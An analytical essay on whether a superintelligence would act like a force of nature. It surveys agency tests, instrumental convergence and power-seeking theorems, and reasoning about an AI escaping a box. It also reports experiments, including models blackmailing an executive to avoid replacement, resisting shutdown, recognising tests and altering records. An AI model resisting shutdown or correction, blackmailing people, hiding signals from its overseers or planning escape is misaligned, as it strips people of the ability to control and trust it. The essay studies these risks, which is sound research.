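The robot differs from the ball in two more ways. An observer can point to the robot as the part that does the work, and a programmer can give it a new target by changing a few cells of its memory, whereas no change that small would make the ball roll somewhere else. For the same reason, the robot is fragile in ways that the valley is not, and cutting one wire may disable it. A superintelligence running on computers would resemble the robot in this respect, at least at first, unlike a hurricane, which nobody can redirect by flipping a bit.

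### Telling agents from devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. An observer watches what goes into a system and what comes out, and considers two explanations. If the system is a "device", some rule connects its inputs to its outputs. If it is an "agent", it chooses outputs that serve some goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes. The observer starts with even odds. Let *D* be the probability that devices would produce the observed behaviour, averaged over all the devices under consideration, and let *G* be the same average for agents. Then

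P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

As an invented example, an agent might produce a certain path with probability 1 in 1,000, and a device with probability 1 in 100,000. If the system was equally likely to be either before the path was observed, observing it raises the probability that the system is an agent to about 99%.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices reacted only to the square in front and the last move, which still allowed more than 10¹⁴ rulebooks. Their agents had only four possible goals, each to reach a particular balloon. A triangle that follows the walls fits a simple rulebook, whereas one that keeps taking the shortest route to the red balloon fits a goal. The method can also allow for an agent that occasionally changes its goal.

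Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is perfectly suited to blocking it, so a test of behaviour alone might classify the rock as an agent. They propose asking whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

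The simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and choosing left gets it with probability 30%. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the percentages swap and the mouse starts going left. This change shows that the mouse originally went right because of the cheese.

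Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where the observer draws its boundary. Suppose someone replaces a heater with a cooler and leaves the old thermostat connected. On a cold day the thermostat switches the cooler on and makes the room colder, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts, but the finished policy generally does not, because its weights no longer change.

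Today's AI agents complicate that last point. Their weights are fixed too, but they read documentation and error messages as they work. If a command stops working and a note explains its replacement, a competent coding agent switches to it without further training. By the standard of *Discovering Agents*, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do.

Neither test has settled which systems are agents. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested only small grids, and attempts experiments in more complex environments using a method that also examines a system's internal workings. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can sort systems into agents and non-agents this way even in principle, because there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. This is a reason not to rely much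 on the word "agent", but an engineer can still find out whether a particular system adapts when someone blocks its path.

### Four systems compared

The table applies the tests to four systems. Their inventors discuss the thermostat, and the other entries extend their reasoning.

| System | Does a goal describe it better than a rule? (Orseau and colleagues) | Does it still reach its target after a disturbance? (Flint) | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? (Kenton and colleagues) |
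|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | Yes, within the heater's capacity | Only if the designers count as part of it |
| Flood | No | Weakly | No |
| Evolution | For the broad result, though not for the next organism | Yes, unless the species dies out | Yes, over generations |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, on the board | Yes, if it calculates from rules that someone can edit; a fixed network would need retraining |

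Evolution does surprisingly well on this test. White fur hides a hare in snow. If the snow stops coming, white fur exposes the hare, and over many generations the hares turn brown. The mouse on the ice may also learn by repeated trials. A process that never looks ahead can therefore pass this test, and none of the three tests detects foresight itself.

A chess program like Deep Blue looks ahead and allows for its opponent's replies. Both chess players see the whole board, so there is nothing to hide, but poker programs bluff. So unlike a flood, machines that nobody credits with human feelings can already look ahead, model an opponent and conceal information, at least within a game.

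### Indifference

In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), Carlsmith calls the attitude behind this claim "deep atheism", a fundamental mistrust of nature and also of bare intelligence. His main example is Yudkowsky. Like an ordinary atheist, a deep atheist denies that a good God made the world, and also doubts that other powerful things, including intelligence, will turn out well if left to themselves.

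Familiar examples show that nature is indifferent to suffering. The larvae of some wasps eat caterpillars alive from the inside, and old elephants starve when their last set of teeth wears out. Yudkowsky also cited an experiment in which beetles bred for small populations supposedly started eating their own species' eggs and larvae. Carlsmith looked up the paper and found that those beetles had done so less than the control group, though the case for nature's indifference hardly depends on that experiment.

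The extension to intelligence rests on the view that reasoning can help a mind get what it wants but can't by itself tell it what to want. Carlsmith sums up Yudkowsky's position as "Mind is just Nature, organized and amplified". Another argument is about probability. Shaking a box of sand will almost never produce a sandcastle. If good values are as specific an arrangement as a sandcastle, an arbitrary mind will almost certainly lack them. Active malice is unlikely for the same reason, since it is also a specific arrangement.

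Carlsmith points out that this depends on what one values. If only the absence of suffering matters, a box of loose sand is already fine. Evidence about the particular case also outweighs such arguments. Most arrangements of atoms aren't cars, but that is no reason to doubt that there is a car in the drive. An AI that developers have trained on human writing and then on examples of good conduct isn't an arbitrary mind, so the sandcastle comparison is little evidence of how it will turn out.

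Some philosophers hold that moral truths exist independently of anyone's wishes and that a good enough reasoner would discover them. On that view, a superintelligence might reason its way out of indifference. Carlsmith is doubtful, and notes that many who hold the view also think an AI could know what is right and still not be moved by it. Barak raises a different objection, that a highly intelligent AI would see the danger of pursuing any single goal to the limit, much as investors learn to diversify. But investors diversify to protect their money, and an AI that cared only about paperclips would likewise guard only against risks to the paperclips.

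Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, observes that people often come to this mistrust through personal tragedy or an encounter with nature's brutality, and hold it more as an emotional disposition than an intellectual belief. He also explores a more hopeful stance he calls optimistic cosmism. The origin of this attitude of mistrust doesn't tell us whether it is correct, but it is a reason to look at how developers build a system before deciding how much to trust it.

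Indifference to people is therefore a coherent possibility, as floods and evolution both illustrate. But a flood is indifferent to everything, whereas a superintelligence with a final goal would act to bring that goal about, so its behavior would depend on whether people were in the way. How much risk this creates is a separate question. In a later essay, Carlsmith finds the risk from power-seeking AI disturbingly large, but calls the idea that AIs will strongly converge on the bad kinds of power-seeking one of the weaker parts of the case. For example, an AI whose goal has a deadline has no use for power after that deadline.

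### Appeals and threats

*You Can't Align a Hurricane* (January 2026), an essay from a project called Axionic, compares a hurricane with a nation. People can track a hurricane, build walls and evacuate the coast, but there is nobody to reach an agreement with. A nation can be just as dangerous, but it can recognise rules, respond to reasons and change course. Other countries can make agreements with it and hold it responsible if it breaks them.

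The essay recommends aiming for AI that is more like a nation than a hurricane. It argues that pure control works on things like storms, but takes more resources and becomes more likely to fail suddenly as the thing being controlled grows more powerful and complex. When control fails, operators have only blunt responses left, such as shutting the system down. An agent brings what the essay calls political dangers, since it could resist, deceive or break its word, but these leave room for pressure and negotiation.

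This is a good objection to the claim that a superintelligence would be deaf to people. An AI with no sympathy for anyone would still have a reason to accept an offer that served its goal and to take seriously a threat to switch it off, but an appeal to pity or shame would not move it.

An AI that understands a threat could comply, or it could try to make sure that nobody can carry the threat out. Similarly, an AI that recognises a rule can follow it or look for a loophole, as a tax adviser does. A deal lasts only while each side can still offer or withhold something the other needs. The questions accompanying the essay include whether a superintelligent agent might become so powerful that it is in effect a force of nature again, and how anyone could tell real responsiveness to reasons from an imitation that breaks down under pressure.

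The claim that threats and offers can't influence a superintelligence, just as they can't influence a hurricane, is false while people can still help or hurt it. The claim becomes more accurate as the gap in power grows, because people lose their leverage. Threats and offers don't affect a hurricane for a different reason, which is that it can't understand anything.

### Scale

A force of nature is not always overwhelming. Fire brigades put out most house fires, and the Dutch have kept the sea off low-lying land for centuries. Someone who compares a superintelligence to a hurricane rather than a kitchen fire is making a claim about how capable it would be, and needs evidence for that claim beyond the comparison itself.

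Yudkowsky's notion of optimisation power at least frames the question correctly. In *Optimization* he argues that an AI with a very great ability to steer the future could kill everyone even if people insisted that it was mechanical and "not really intelligent". He concedes that nobody can measure this power exactly outside small, formal problems. Anyone estimating whether an AI would exceed people's means therefore has to look at what it can do in particular fields, such as breaking into computers or persuading people.

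The comparison also obscures a difference in where the power comes from. A hurricane draws its energy from hundreds of miles of warm ocean, which no one can take away. An AI needs chips and electricity that somebody owns, so its operators can stop it by cutting off the supply, as long as they still control it.

### Pressure on weak points

The force of water on a levee depends on the water's depth. Water pushes no harder on a cracked section than on the sound one beside it, and the cracked section gives way first only because it is weaker. An engineer can therefore calculate the greatest load in advance, and reinforcing one section will not shift that load.

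Evolution is a closer match for something that gets around defences. When doctors use an antibiotic widely, most of the bacteria die, but a few may carry a mutation that protects them, and their descendants spread. This process can defeat a drug that people designed, even though nothing in it understands the drug. It does so through enormous numbers of failures, and a laboratory could observe many of them while there was still time to change the drug.

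A chess program considers many bad moves but plays only the one it settles on, so its opponent never sees the rest. A superintelligence able to model its surroundings might test escape plans internally in the same way, and leave a barrier alone until it found a plan it expected to work. Its guards could not rely on a warning like the rising water before a flood, so a barrier that is adequate against a natural hazard may be inadequate against an opponent that plans this way.

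Like a flood wall, a fixed barrier around a superintelligence is only as strong as its weakest part. But the flood analogy exaggerates how surely a superintelligence would find that part. Water touches every part of the wall at once, while even a very capable search takes time and can miss weaknesses.

### Lawlike behaviour

Forecasters can predict how high a river will rise on Thursday and which streets it will reach first. The regularity that Yudkowsky found in Kasparov's games lets us predict that Kasparov will beat Mr. G, but not which moves he will make, so it doesn't help Mr. G decide which square to defend. Somebody guarding a superintelligence would likewise mostly need to know what steps it would take.

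Even the result is predictable only to someone who knows the goal. A visitor who didn't know whether the driver was going to the airport or the beach couldn't say where the car would stop. Yudkowsky suggests that some things can be inferred without knowing the goal. An explorer who found alien cables made of an excellent superconductor could tell that something had solved the problem of carrying electricity, even without knowing what the electricity was for. By the same reasoning, someone who didn't know an AI's final goal might still foresee that it would want electricity and computers.

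A capable agent is also less lawlike than a storm because predictions about it may change its behavior, whereas a forecast has no effect on a hurricane. An AI that can read might come across a description of the signs its operators watch for, and if those signs would get it shut down, it would have a reason not to show them.

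## Why an AI without human feelings might still try to escape

Even without knowing an AI's final goal, people can guess at some of the things it would find useful. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence* points out that drivers have many different destinations, but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel. Instrumental convergence is the idea that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different aims would pursue them. For an AI, the usual candidates are continued operation, resources such as computers and money, and freedom of action. A box limits all of these, so an AI could have a reason to leave it without feeling any wish for liberty.

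### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made this argument for advanced AI systems of any design. He called the shared tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so if it chooses its actions by how much good chess will follow from them, it will try to stop people from turning it off. It will also copy itself onto other machines and take resources that would help it play. Omohundro compares it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", although his reasoning doesn't depend on the robot having a personality.

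The robot would treat a barrier as a problem to solve. Suppose its designers made it feel revulsion at altering its own code, to keep it from improving itself. Omohundro suggests it might build a second program to do the altered computations. He calls self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature", and thinks designers would do better to accept it than to fight it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. Most people file their tax returns because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, an AI could have a reason to survive without valuing its existence for its own sake. If its final goal concerns the future, it can usually do more to achieve that goal by continuing to exist.

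Bostrom adds that an AI need not preserve a particular machine to survive. Software can make exact copies of itself, so an AI might let its operators delete the original if a copy elsewhere would carry on with the same goal, though a human prisoner would probably refuse to die on the same terms.

### What the argument assumes

On this account, an AI has a reason to try to escape if four things are true of it:

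1. It has goals about the world.
2. It plans over spans long enough for the results of an escape to matter.
3. It knows its situation, including that operators can stop it and that there is an outside.
4. It expects to do better outside, after allowing for the chance of failure.

The premises do not include fear, resentment or love of freedom. Any of them could still be false of a particular AI, and each of the main objections is to one of them.

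### Goals about the world

In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that AI never needed to evolve, so it did not develop the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), similarly objects that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, which he considers only the ability to find new means to a goal. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, Pinker blames the fear on a confused view of intelligence as a wish-granting potion that agents have in different amounts.

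They are right that intelligence doesn't bring a wish for power, and Bostrom agrees. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on an island. But the chess robot doesn't wish for power either. It resists being switched off so that it can keep playing chess, so we can't expect it to cooperate just because it lacks a survival instinct. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls critics who called his argument anthropomorphic or said that it applied only to emotional systems. He replies that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows the logic, which involves only a goal and the means to it.

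Pinker's point about which goals an AI would have is stronger. In another passage, reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says a system that pursued paperclips while oblivious to every other goal would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent one and give it power. Such a system could still be very good at prediction and planning, which is roughly what Bostrom means by intelligence. Whether developers might produce one by accident depends on how training shapes an AI's goals.

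The premise excludes some very capable systems. Deep Blue evaluated chess positions, and no chess position represents an engineer about to unplug the machine. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, has a goal about games played in the world, where engineers can interrupt them.

Katja Grace, a researcher who has surveyed AI experts about the future of the field, has objected that an AI's goals might be too incoherent to push it steadily in any direction. Omohundro had argued that incoherence wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every leg. A self-improving AI would therefore have a reason to remove such faults from itself. Bostrom is less sure that this pressure is general. In the related case of inconsistent beliefs, he notes that an agent may lose little by keeping them if it never meets a bookmaker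 clever enough to exploit them. But an escape does not require perfect coherence, since some human prisoners escape despite having inconsistent preferences.

### Planning over long spans

An AI that cares only about the reply it is writing gains nothing from still running next week. Grace has suggested that AI systems might have short-term goals like this, or limited goals that they can fully achieve.

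Bostrom argues that even a bounded goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could lead an AI to gather resources without end. After making the paperclips, the AI could check that there were 32 and that each met the specification, then check again and again, with each check adding a little less to its confidence. It would continue for as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. Those conditions are hard to meet for an AI in a box, because an escape attempt can fail, and the AI might then lose the paperclips it already has.

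Developers have commercial reasons to build systems that plan further ahead. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that an AI able to carry out complex plans by itself could substitute for human workers, which would make it enormously valuable. Agents already handle day-long software jobs, which give them some reason to avoid interruptions until the work is done, but no obvious reason to set up a secret copy that will run for years.

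Omohundro and Bostrom both argue that an AI that plans far ahead would normally protect its current goals, because a later version with different goals would do less to achieve them. It might then try to leave a box simply to avoid retraining. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes their argument, saying that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to do what its goals require, since it no longer has that goal. That may show that changing one's goals need not be irrational, but an AI that ranks possible futures by its present goals would still tend to favour those in which it keeps them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a bias towards preserving desires even in agents whose desires are random.

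### Knowing the situation

An AI can't plan an escape unless it knows that there is somewhere to go. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. An early learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room. Programmers could not get it to leave by changing the rewards for treasure in other rooms, because it never found that treasure. A better algorithm finds the other rooms, so the right rewards can send it there. Turner and Tadepalli argue that an optimal agent would often have had an incentive to resist shutdown, but that AI agents in 2022 did not resist because they could not learn such complex sequences of actions.

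A language model has less to discover for itself because its training text describes data centres, off switches and safety tests. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) includes this kind of knowledge in its account of how AI could go wrong. A model with bad goals would behave well as long as it predicted that supervisors would penalise anything else. The rewards for this good behaviour would strengthen the bad goals behind it. Once the model noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. This is a hypothesis about future systems, and experiments on current models can test only parts of it.

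### More outcomes outside than inside

The premise that an AI expects to do better outside its box has received the most mathematical attention. Suppose that an AI can bring about one outcome inside the box and three outside it, and that it can leave without risk. Nobody knows its goal, so suppose also that the goal gives the four outcomes different values at random, with no outcome favoured. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest value. In three cases out of four, the highest-valued outcome is outside, and the AI does best by leaving even though it doesn't value being outside for its own sake.

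Swapping values gives the same result. For example, a goal that gives the inside outcome a value of 10 and the three others 5, 3 and 0 favours staying. Swapping the 10 with any of the other values produces a goal that favours leaving. The same swaps work for any goal that favours staying, so each one has three counterparts that favour leaving.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem using this kind of swapping. Its agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Suppose that going right leaves the agent with more possible futures than going left, and that the futures on the left would match some of those on the right if someone relabelled the states. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states on each side only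 by choosing that side. Then for every reward function that makes left better, swapping the rewards of matching states gives one that makes right better. At least as many rearrangements of the rewards therefore favour going right as favour going left.

Turner and colleagues apply the idea to the video game *Pac-Man*, in a situation where a ghost kills the player if he goes left, while going right leads to thousands of possible later situations. They consider agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, so only where an agent ends up matters. Going right is best for most reward functions, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real scoring. Shutdown works in the same way as the ghost, because an agent that has shut down stays in one state for ever, and under most reward functions some other state is a better place to finish. Turner and colleagues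 emphasise that this tendency follows from the structure of the environment and does not depend on attributing human traits to the agent.

They define power as an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do on average across those goals. If the value of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with all numbers equally likely, an agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in the better of two states gets 2/3.

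Turner and Tadepalli later showed that the agent does not have to be optimal, as long as different settings, such as different rewards in training, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. If each setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has *n* partners that lead to the larger set, and no two settings share a partner, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set. In the box example, *n* is 3, which again gives three quarters. The result does not cover a program that does the same thing whatever it is rewarded for, or one whose immediate actions people can redirect but whose final outcome they cannot.

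These results are counts of possible goals and don't measure how likely developers are to produce such a goal. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### The risk of getting caught

Real escapes can fail. Suppose that staying in the box is worth 10 to an AI, a successful escape is worth 100, and getting caught is worth 0. If the escape succeeds with probability *p*, trying it is worth 100*p* on average, so it pays when *p* is above 10%. Now suppose that staying is worth 9.9 and success is worth only 10, with getting caught still at 0. The attempt pays only if 10*p* is more than 9.9, which means a chance of success above 99%. In general, it pays when

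*p* > (stay − caught) / (success − caught).

In both cases the AI would do better outside. But when staying is worth 9.9, it already has nearly everything it could gain, so even a small risk is enough to deter it from escaping. An AI that has made its 32 paperclips is probably in this position. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would take much greater risks, since it could make far more outside a box than inside one.

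Tarsney proves a more general version for agents that maximise expected value, as the AI does here. Suppose one position would let an agent do better than another, whatever its goal. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it will accept a small enough risk of a bad result to reach the better position. Survival is usually a better position in this sense, because a surviving agent can do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, or do something else.

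The count of goals can also include the risk of failure. There is still one outcome inside the box and three outside, each with a random value between 0 and 1, and getting caught is worth 0. If the AI's chance of success is *p* and the best outside outcome is worth *m*, trying to escape is worth *pm* on average. The chance that the inside outcome is worth less than this is also *pm*. Since the best of three random values averages 3/4, trying to escape is the better choice for 3*p*/4 of all goals. That is 75% if success is certain, as before, but 37.5% if the AI has an even chance and 7.5% if it has one chance in ten.

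Adding more outcomes outside makes little difference. With *k* of them the share is *pk*/(*k* + 1), which is always less than *p*. On these assumptions, most goals would not favour an unlikely escape attempt, however many things an AI could do outside. That would change if typical goals made almost every outcome nearly worthless and a few superb, because an AI with such a goal would probably have little to lose by trying.

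### Goals that come from training

Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help with most goals from the claim that agents would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that many AIs would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that nation-states may seek power without destroying every competitor, because they may also give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

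Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about what an agent will do by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit a crime. Similarly, most rearrangements of an AI's values might favour resisting shutdown even though its training had made those values very unlikely.

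Another of his examples is Dreamland, a large network of states that an AI can enter but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If only the number of available states mattered, a big enough Dreamland should attract most agents, and developers could deal with the danger by telling AIs about it. A sensible agent would more likely regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but then counting states is also a poor way to predict whether it would avoid shutdown. One could plausibly reply that many goals depend on an agent's money or computing power, while few depend on which sheep it counts. This reply relies on some knowledge of the goals that agents actually have.

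Gallow's results are modest even assuming that desires are random. Besides the bias towards preserving desires, he finds one towards choices that leave less to chance. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering humans might reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises the more basic difficulty that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Bostrom himself writes of raising the chance that the agent achieves its goal.

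Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, show how the theorems could still apply after training. Suppose a trained agent enters a new situation in which it can either shut down or carry on. Many different goals would have earned it the same rewards in training, but they would not all lead to the same choice now. Swapping the values of shutdown and a state the agent can keep returning to does not change its past rewards. Under certain assumptions, the counting argument therefore applies to the goals that training has not ruled out.

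This is a good answer to the claim that training makes the theorems irrelevant, but a weaker forecast, because the goals that training leaves open need not be equally likely. Thorstad expects language models to generalise more sensibly than the simple agents in the usual examples, such as one that learned to hoard keys when its makers wanted it to open chests. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer sooner, and it refused for the right moral reasons. Its answer is evidence that it understands what people want, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a dangerous AI to understand that too. The answer is much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do given a real opportunity.

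Developers might also train an AI to dislike seeking power, regardless of what the power would let it do. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion would outweigh any gain. Someone who knew nothing about the AI would have no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, but developers know something about the AI because they train it. They would still find it difficult to check that the aversion would hold in situations they have not tested.

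### How much power is on offer

Tarsney asks how much anyone could predict about agents whose goals were completely unknown, though he does not claim that real AIs will have random goals. His answer is mixed, because people can't always compare different kinds of power.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto rules out one of them, which leaves the others with a 1/3 chance each. A boost raises the chance of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one will prefer the veto, because the boost would leave a 1/6 chance of the outcome it dislikes. An agent that likes only one outcome will prefer the boost, since 1/2 is better than 1/3. Nobody can say which option more agents would choose without some information about their goals.

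By escaping, an AI in a box could gain more freedom of action but lose reliable hardware and the cooperation of its operators. Bostrom also acknowledges that agents may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources if they lack the technology to do so efficiently or if rivals of similar strength have already claimed them.

These comparisons matter less as the amount of power increases. An agent that could bring about any outcome with near certainty would have no reason to choose between a veto and a boost. Tarsney therefore thinks power-seeking is easiest to predict in agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Even they might hold back if they expected a very good result anyway, or if seeking power required large sacrifices. In a world of many competing agents, where none had a good chance of such power, instrumental convergence might be of little use in predicting their behavior.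 So the argument is stronger for a superintelligence with no equals than for an ordinary AI agent among many.

One agent's power also doesn't always come at the expense of others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza without anyone losing anything. Conflict becomes likely when agents want different things and will not give way, as would be the case with an AI that does better outside its box and operators determined to keep it in.

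### Escape without a wish for freedom

A superintelligence could lack human feelings, as a flood does, and still try to escape. Omohundro's chess robot illustrates how. The robot predicts the results of each available action and chooses the one that leads to the most good chess. If the best plan it finds involves copying itself to another computer, it will do that, even if it doesn't hate confinement or enjoy freedom. We can call its goal a motive, provided we don't also expect the feelings that would accompany that motive in a person.

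This explanation works only for a process that plans. Floods and drug-resistant bacteria get past barriers without looking ahead, and a computer worm spreads by following fixed instructions. An AI could leave its box in a similarly mindless way, through an accident or a habit that training happened to reward. But an AI escaping this way would not wait for a better moment, hide what it was going to do, or choose an untried route because it expected that route to work. To do those things, it would have to model its surroundings and compare possible futures. Such an AI would lack feelings, as a flood does, but it would plan ahead like a prisoner preparing to break out.

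Even so, a planner with no feelings would behave differently from most prisoners. A prisoner who hates his cell may take a desperate chance, or want to leave even if he has nowhere to go. An AI that treated escape only as a means to its goal would stay if the box already gave it what the goal required, or if its chances of success were too low. It might return if conditions outside got worse. It would not be frustrated while it waited, so its guards could not take its calm as a sign that it had no plan to leave.

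## What experiments on current models show about motives

Nobody can observe a superintelligence, but current models sometimes cheat, deceive or threaten people without being asked to. Researchers can vary the circumstances to find out why. Suppose a company's email assistant threatens an engineer who is about to replace it. At least four explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

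If a model makes threats to finish a task, it should stop when they wouldn't help. If it is imitating a character, such as a cornered computer from science fiction, changing what it has read about AI should change how often it makes threats. If training rewarded a habit, the model should repeat it in situations that resemble its training, even where it gains nothing. If the model is doing what the author of the test scenario seems to want, the threats should disappear once the scenario stops hinting at them. Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, a model might have learned about blackmail from fiction and use it to finish a task.

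### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model reads the company's email and learns that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. The company's plans also conflict with the goal in the model's instructions. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

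The researchers then tested the two pressures separately. When the models faced replacement but their goals didn't conflict with the company's, nearly all of them still blackmailed the executive in some runs, though several did so less often. To test a conflict of goals without any threat to the models, the researchers used a scenario in which the models could leak confidential documents to a competitor, and every model did so at least occasionally. With neither pressure, the models almost never misbehaved.

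The leaks fit the explanation that models misbehave to complete a task, since leaking served the assigned goal and nothing threatened the model. That explanation fits less well when a model blackmails someone without a conflict of goals. If the company still wants what the model wants, a successor would presumably carry on the work, so a model that cared only about the task would have little reason to stop the replacement. Imitation explains this blackmail more easily, because computers in fiction fight to survive no matter what will take over their duties.

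Models in these tests also behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real, as The Jerusalem Post notes. The researchers had Claude Opus 4 first consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it decided the situation was real and in about 7% of those where it decided it was a test. A model that was merely playing along should have blackmailed more often when it thought it was in a test. But the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, and in runs where it was already inclined to behave well, it may also have been more inclined to call the situation a test.

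### The comparison with ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, repeat the mistakes of failed attempts to teach apes language. Several teams in the 1960s and 1970s believed they had succeeded. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to succeed too, but he recorded every exchange between the chimpanzee Nim and Nim's trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. One of Nim's "sentences" of 16 signs was almost entirely repeated requests for an orange.

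Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, find similar faults in research on scheming. Much of the evidence is anecdotal. People often say that GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), but leave out that a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing. Many studies also lack a suitable control condition. In one well-known study of models that deliberately underperform, researchers had instructed or trained the models to do so, so the results may show only that models follow instructions.

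Several studies have found that models sometimes resist being shut down. Summerfield and colleagues reply that researchers often give the model conflicting instructions, such as to answer as many questions as possible and to turn itself off. They compare this with telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. The model might waver between the desserts in the same way without seeming to threaten humanity.

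Critics of the blackmail study say its scenario pushed models towards blackmail. According to the study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The critics also question whether words such as "willing" and "pretending" suit a system that can play many characters. A model that convincingly plays a harmful character may not cause harm outside that role.

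These objections apply to some studies more than others. The blackmail study had a control condition with almost no misconduct, which shows that the pressures made a difference. A contrived scene is also a reasonable way to find out whether something can happen at all. In an earlier study, a simulated stock trader lied about insider dealing. The researchers called this result only an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how often such lying would occur in practice. Summerfield and colleagues accept that scheming is possible in principle, but object that other people cite such results as firmer evidence than they are.

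The Next Web (2026) argues, much as Shanahan and colleagues did, that role-played self-preservation does as much harm as the real thing. That is true of any single act of blackmail, but preventing more blackmail requires knowing when it is likely to happen, which depends on why models do it. Rewriting the stories a model learns from might stop a model that was imitating them, but would do much less to stop one that had worked out for itself that blackmail was useful.

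### A score of zero

The Next Web reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test. But the Haiku 4.5 system card, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model, gives a reason to doubt such results. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), Anthropic declined to report full results because the model often remarked that the scenes looked like tests. Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it made no remark, and did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in a real emergency.

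A score of zero might therefore mean that the models no longer resort to blackmail or that they recognise this particular test. Anthropic has since looked for misconduct in a wider range of simulated jobs, and describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Science fiction rarely depicts misconduct of this kind, so imitation of evil computers is a less obvious explanation, though the models' training data also includes many accounts of dishonest office workers.

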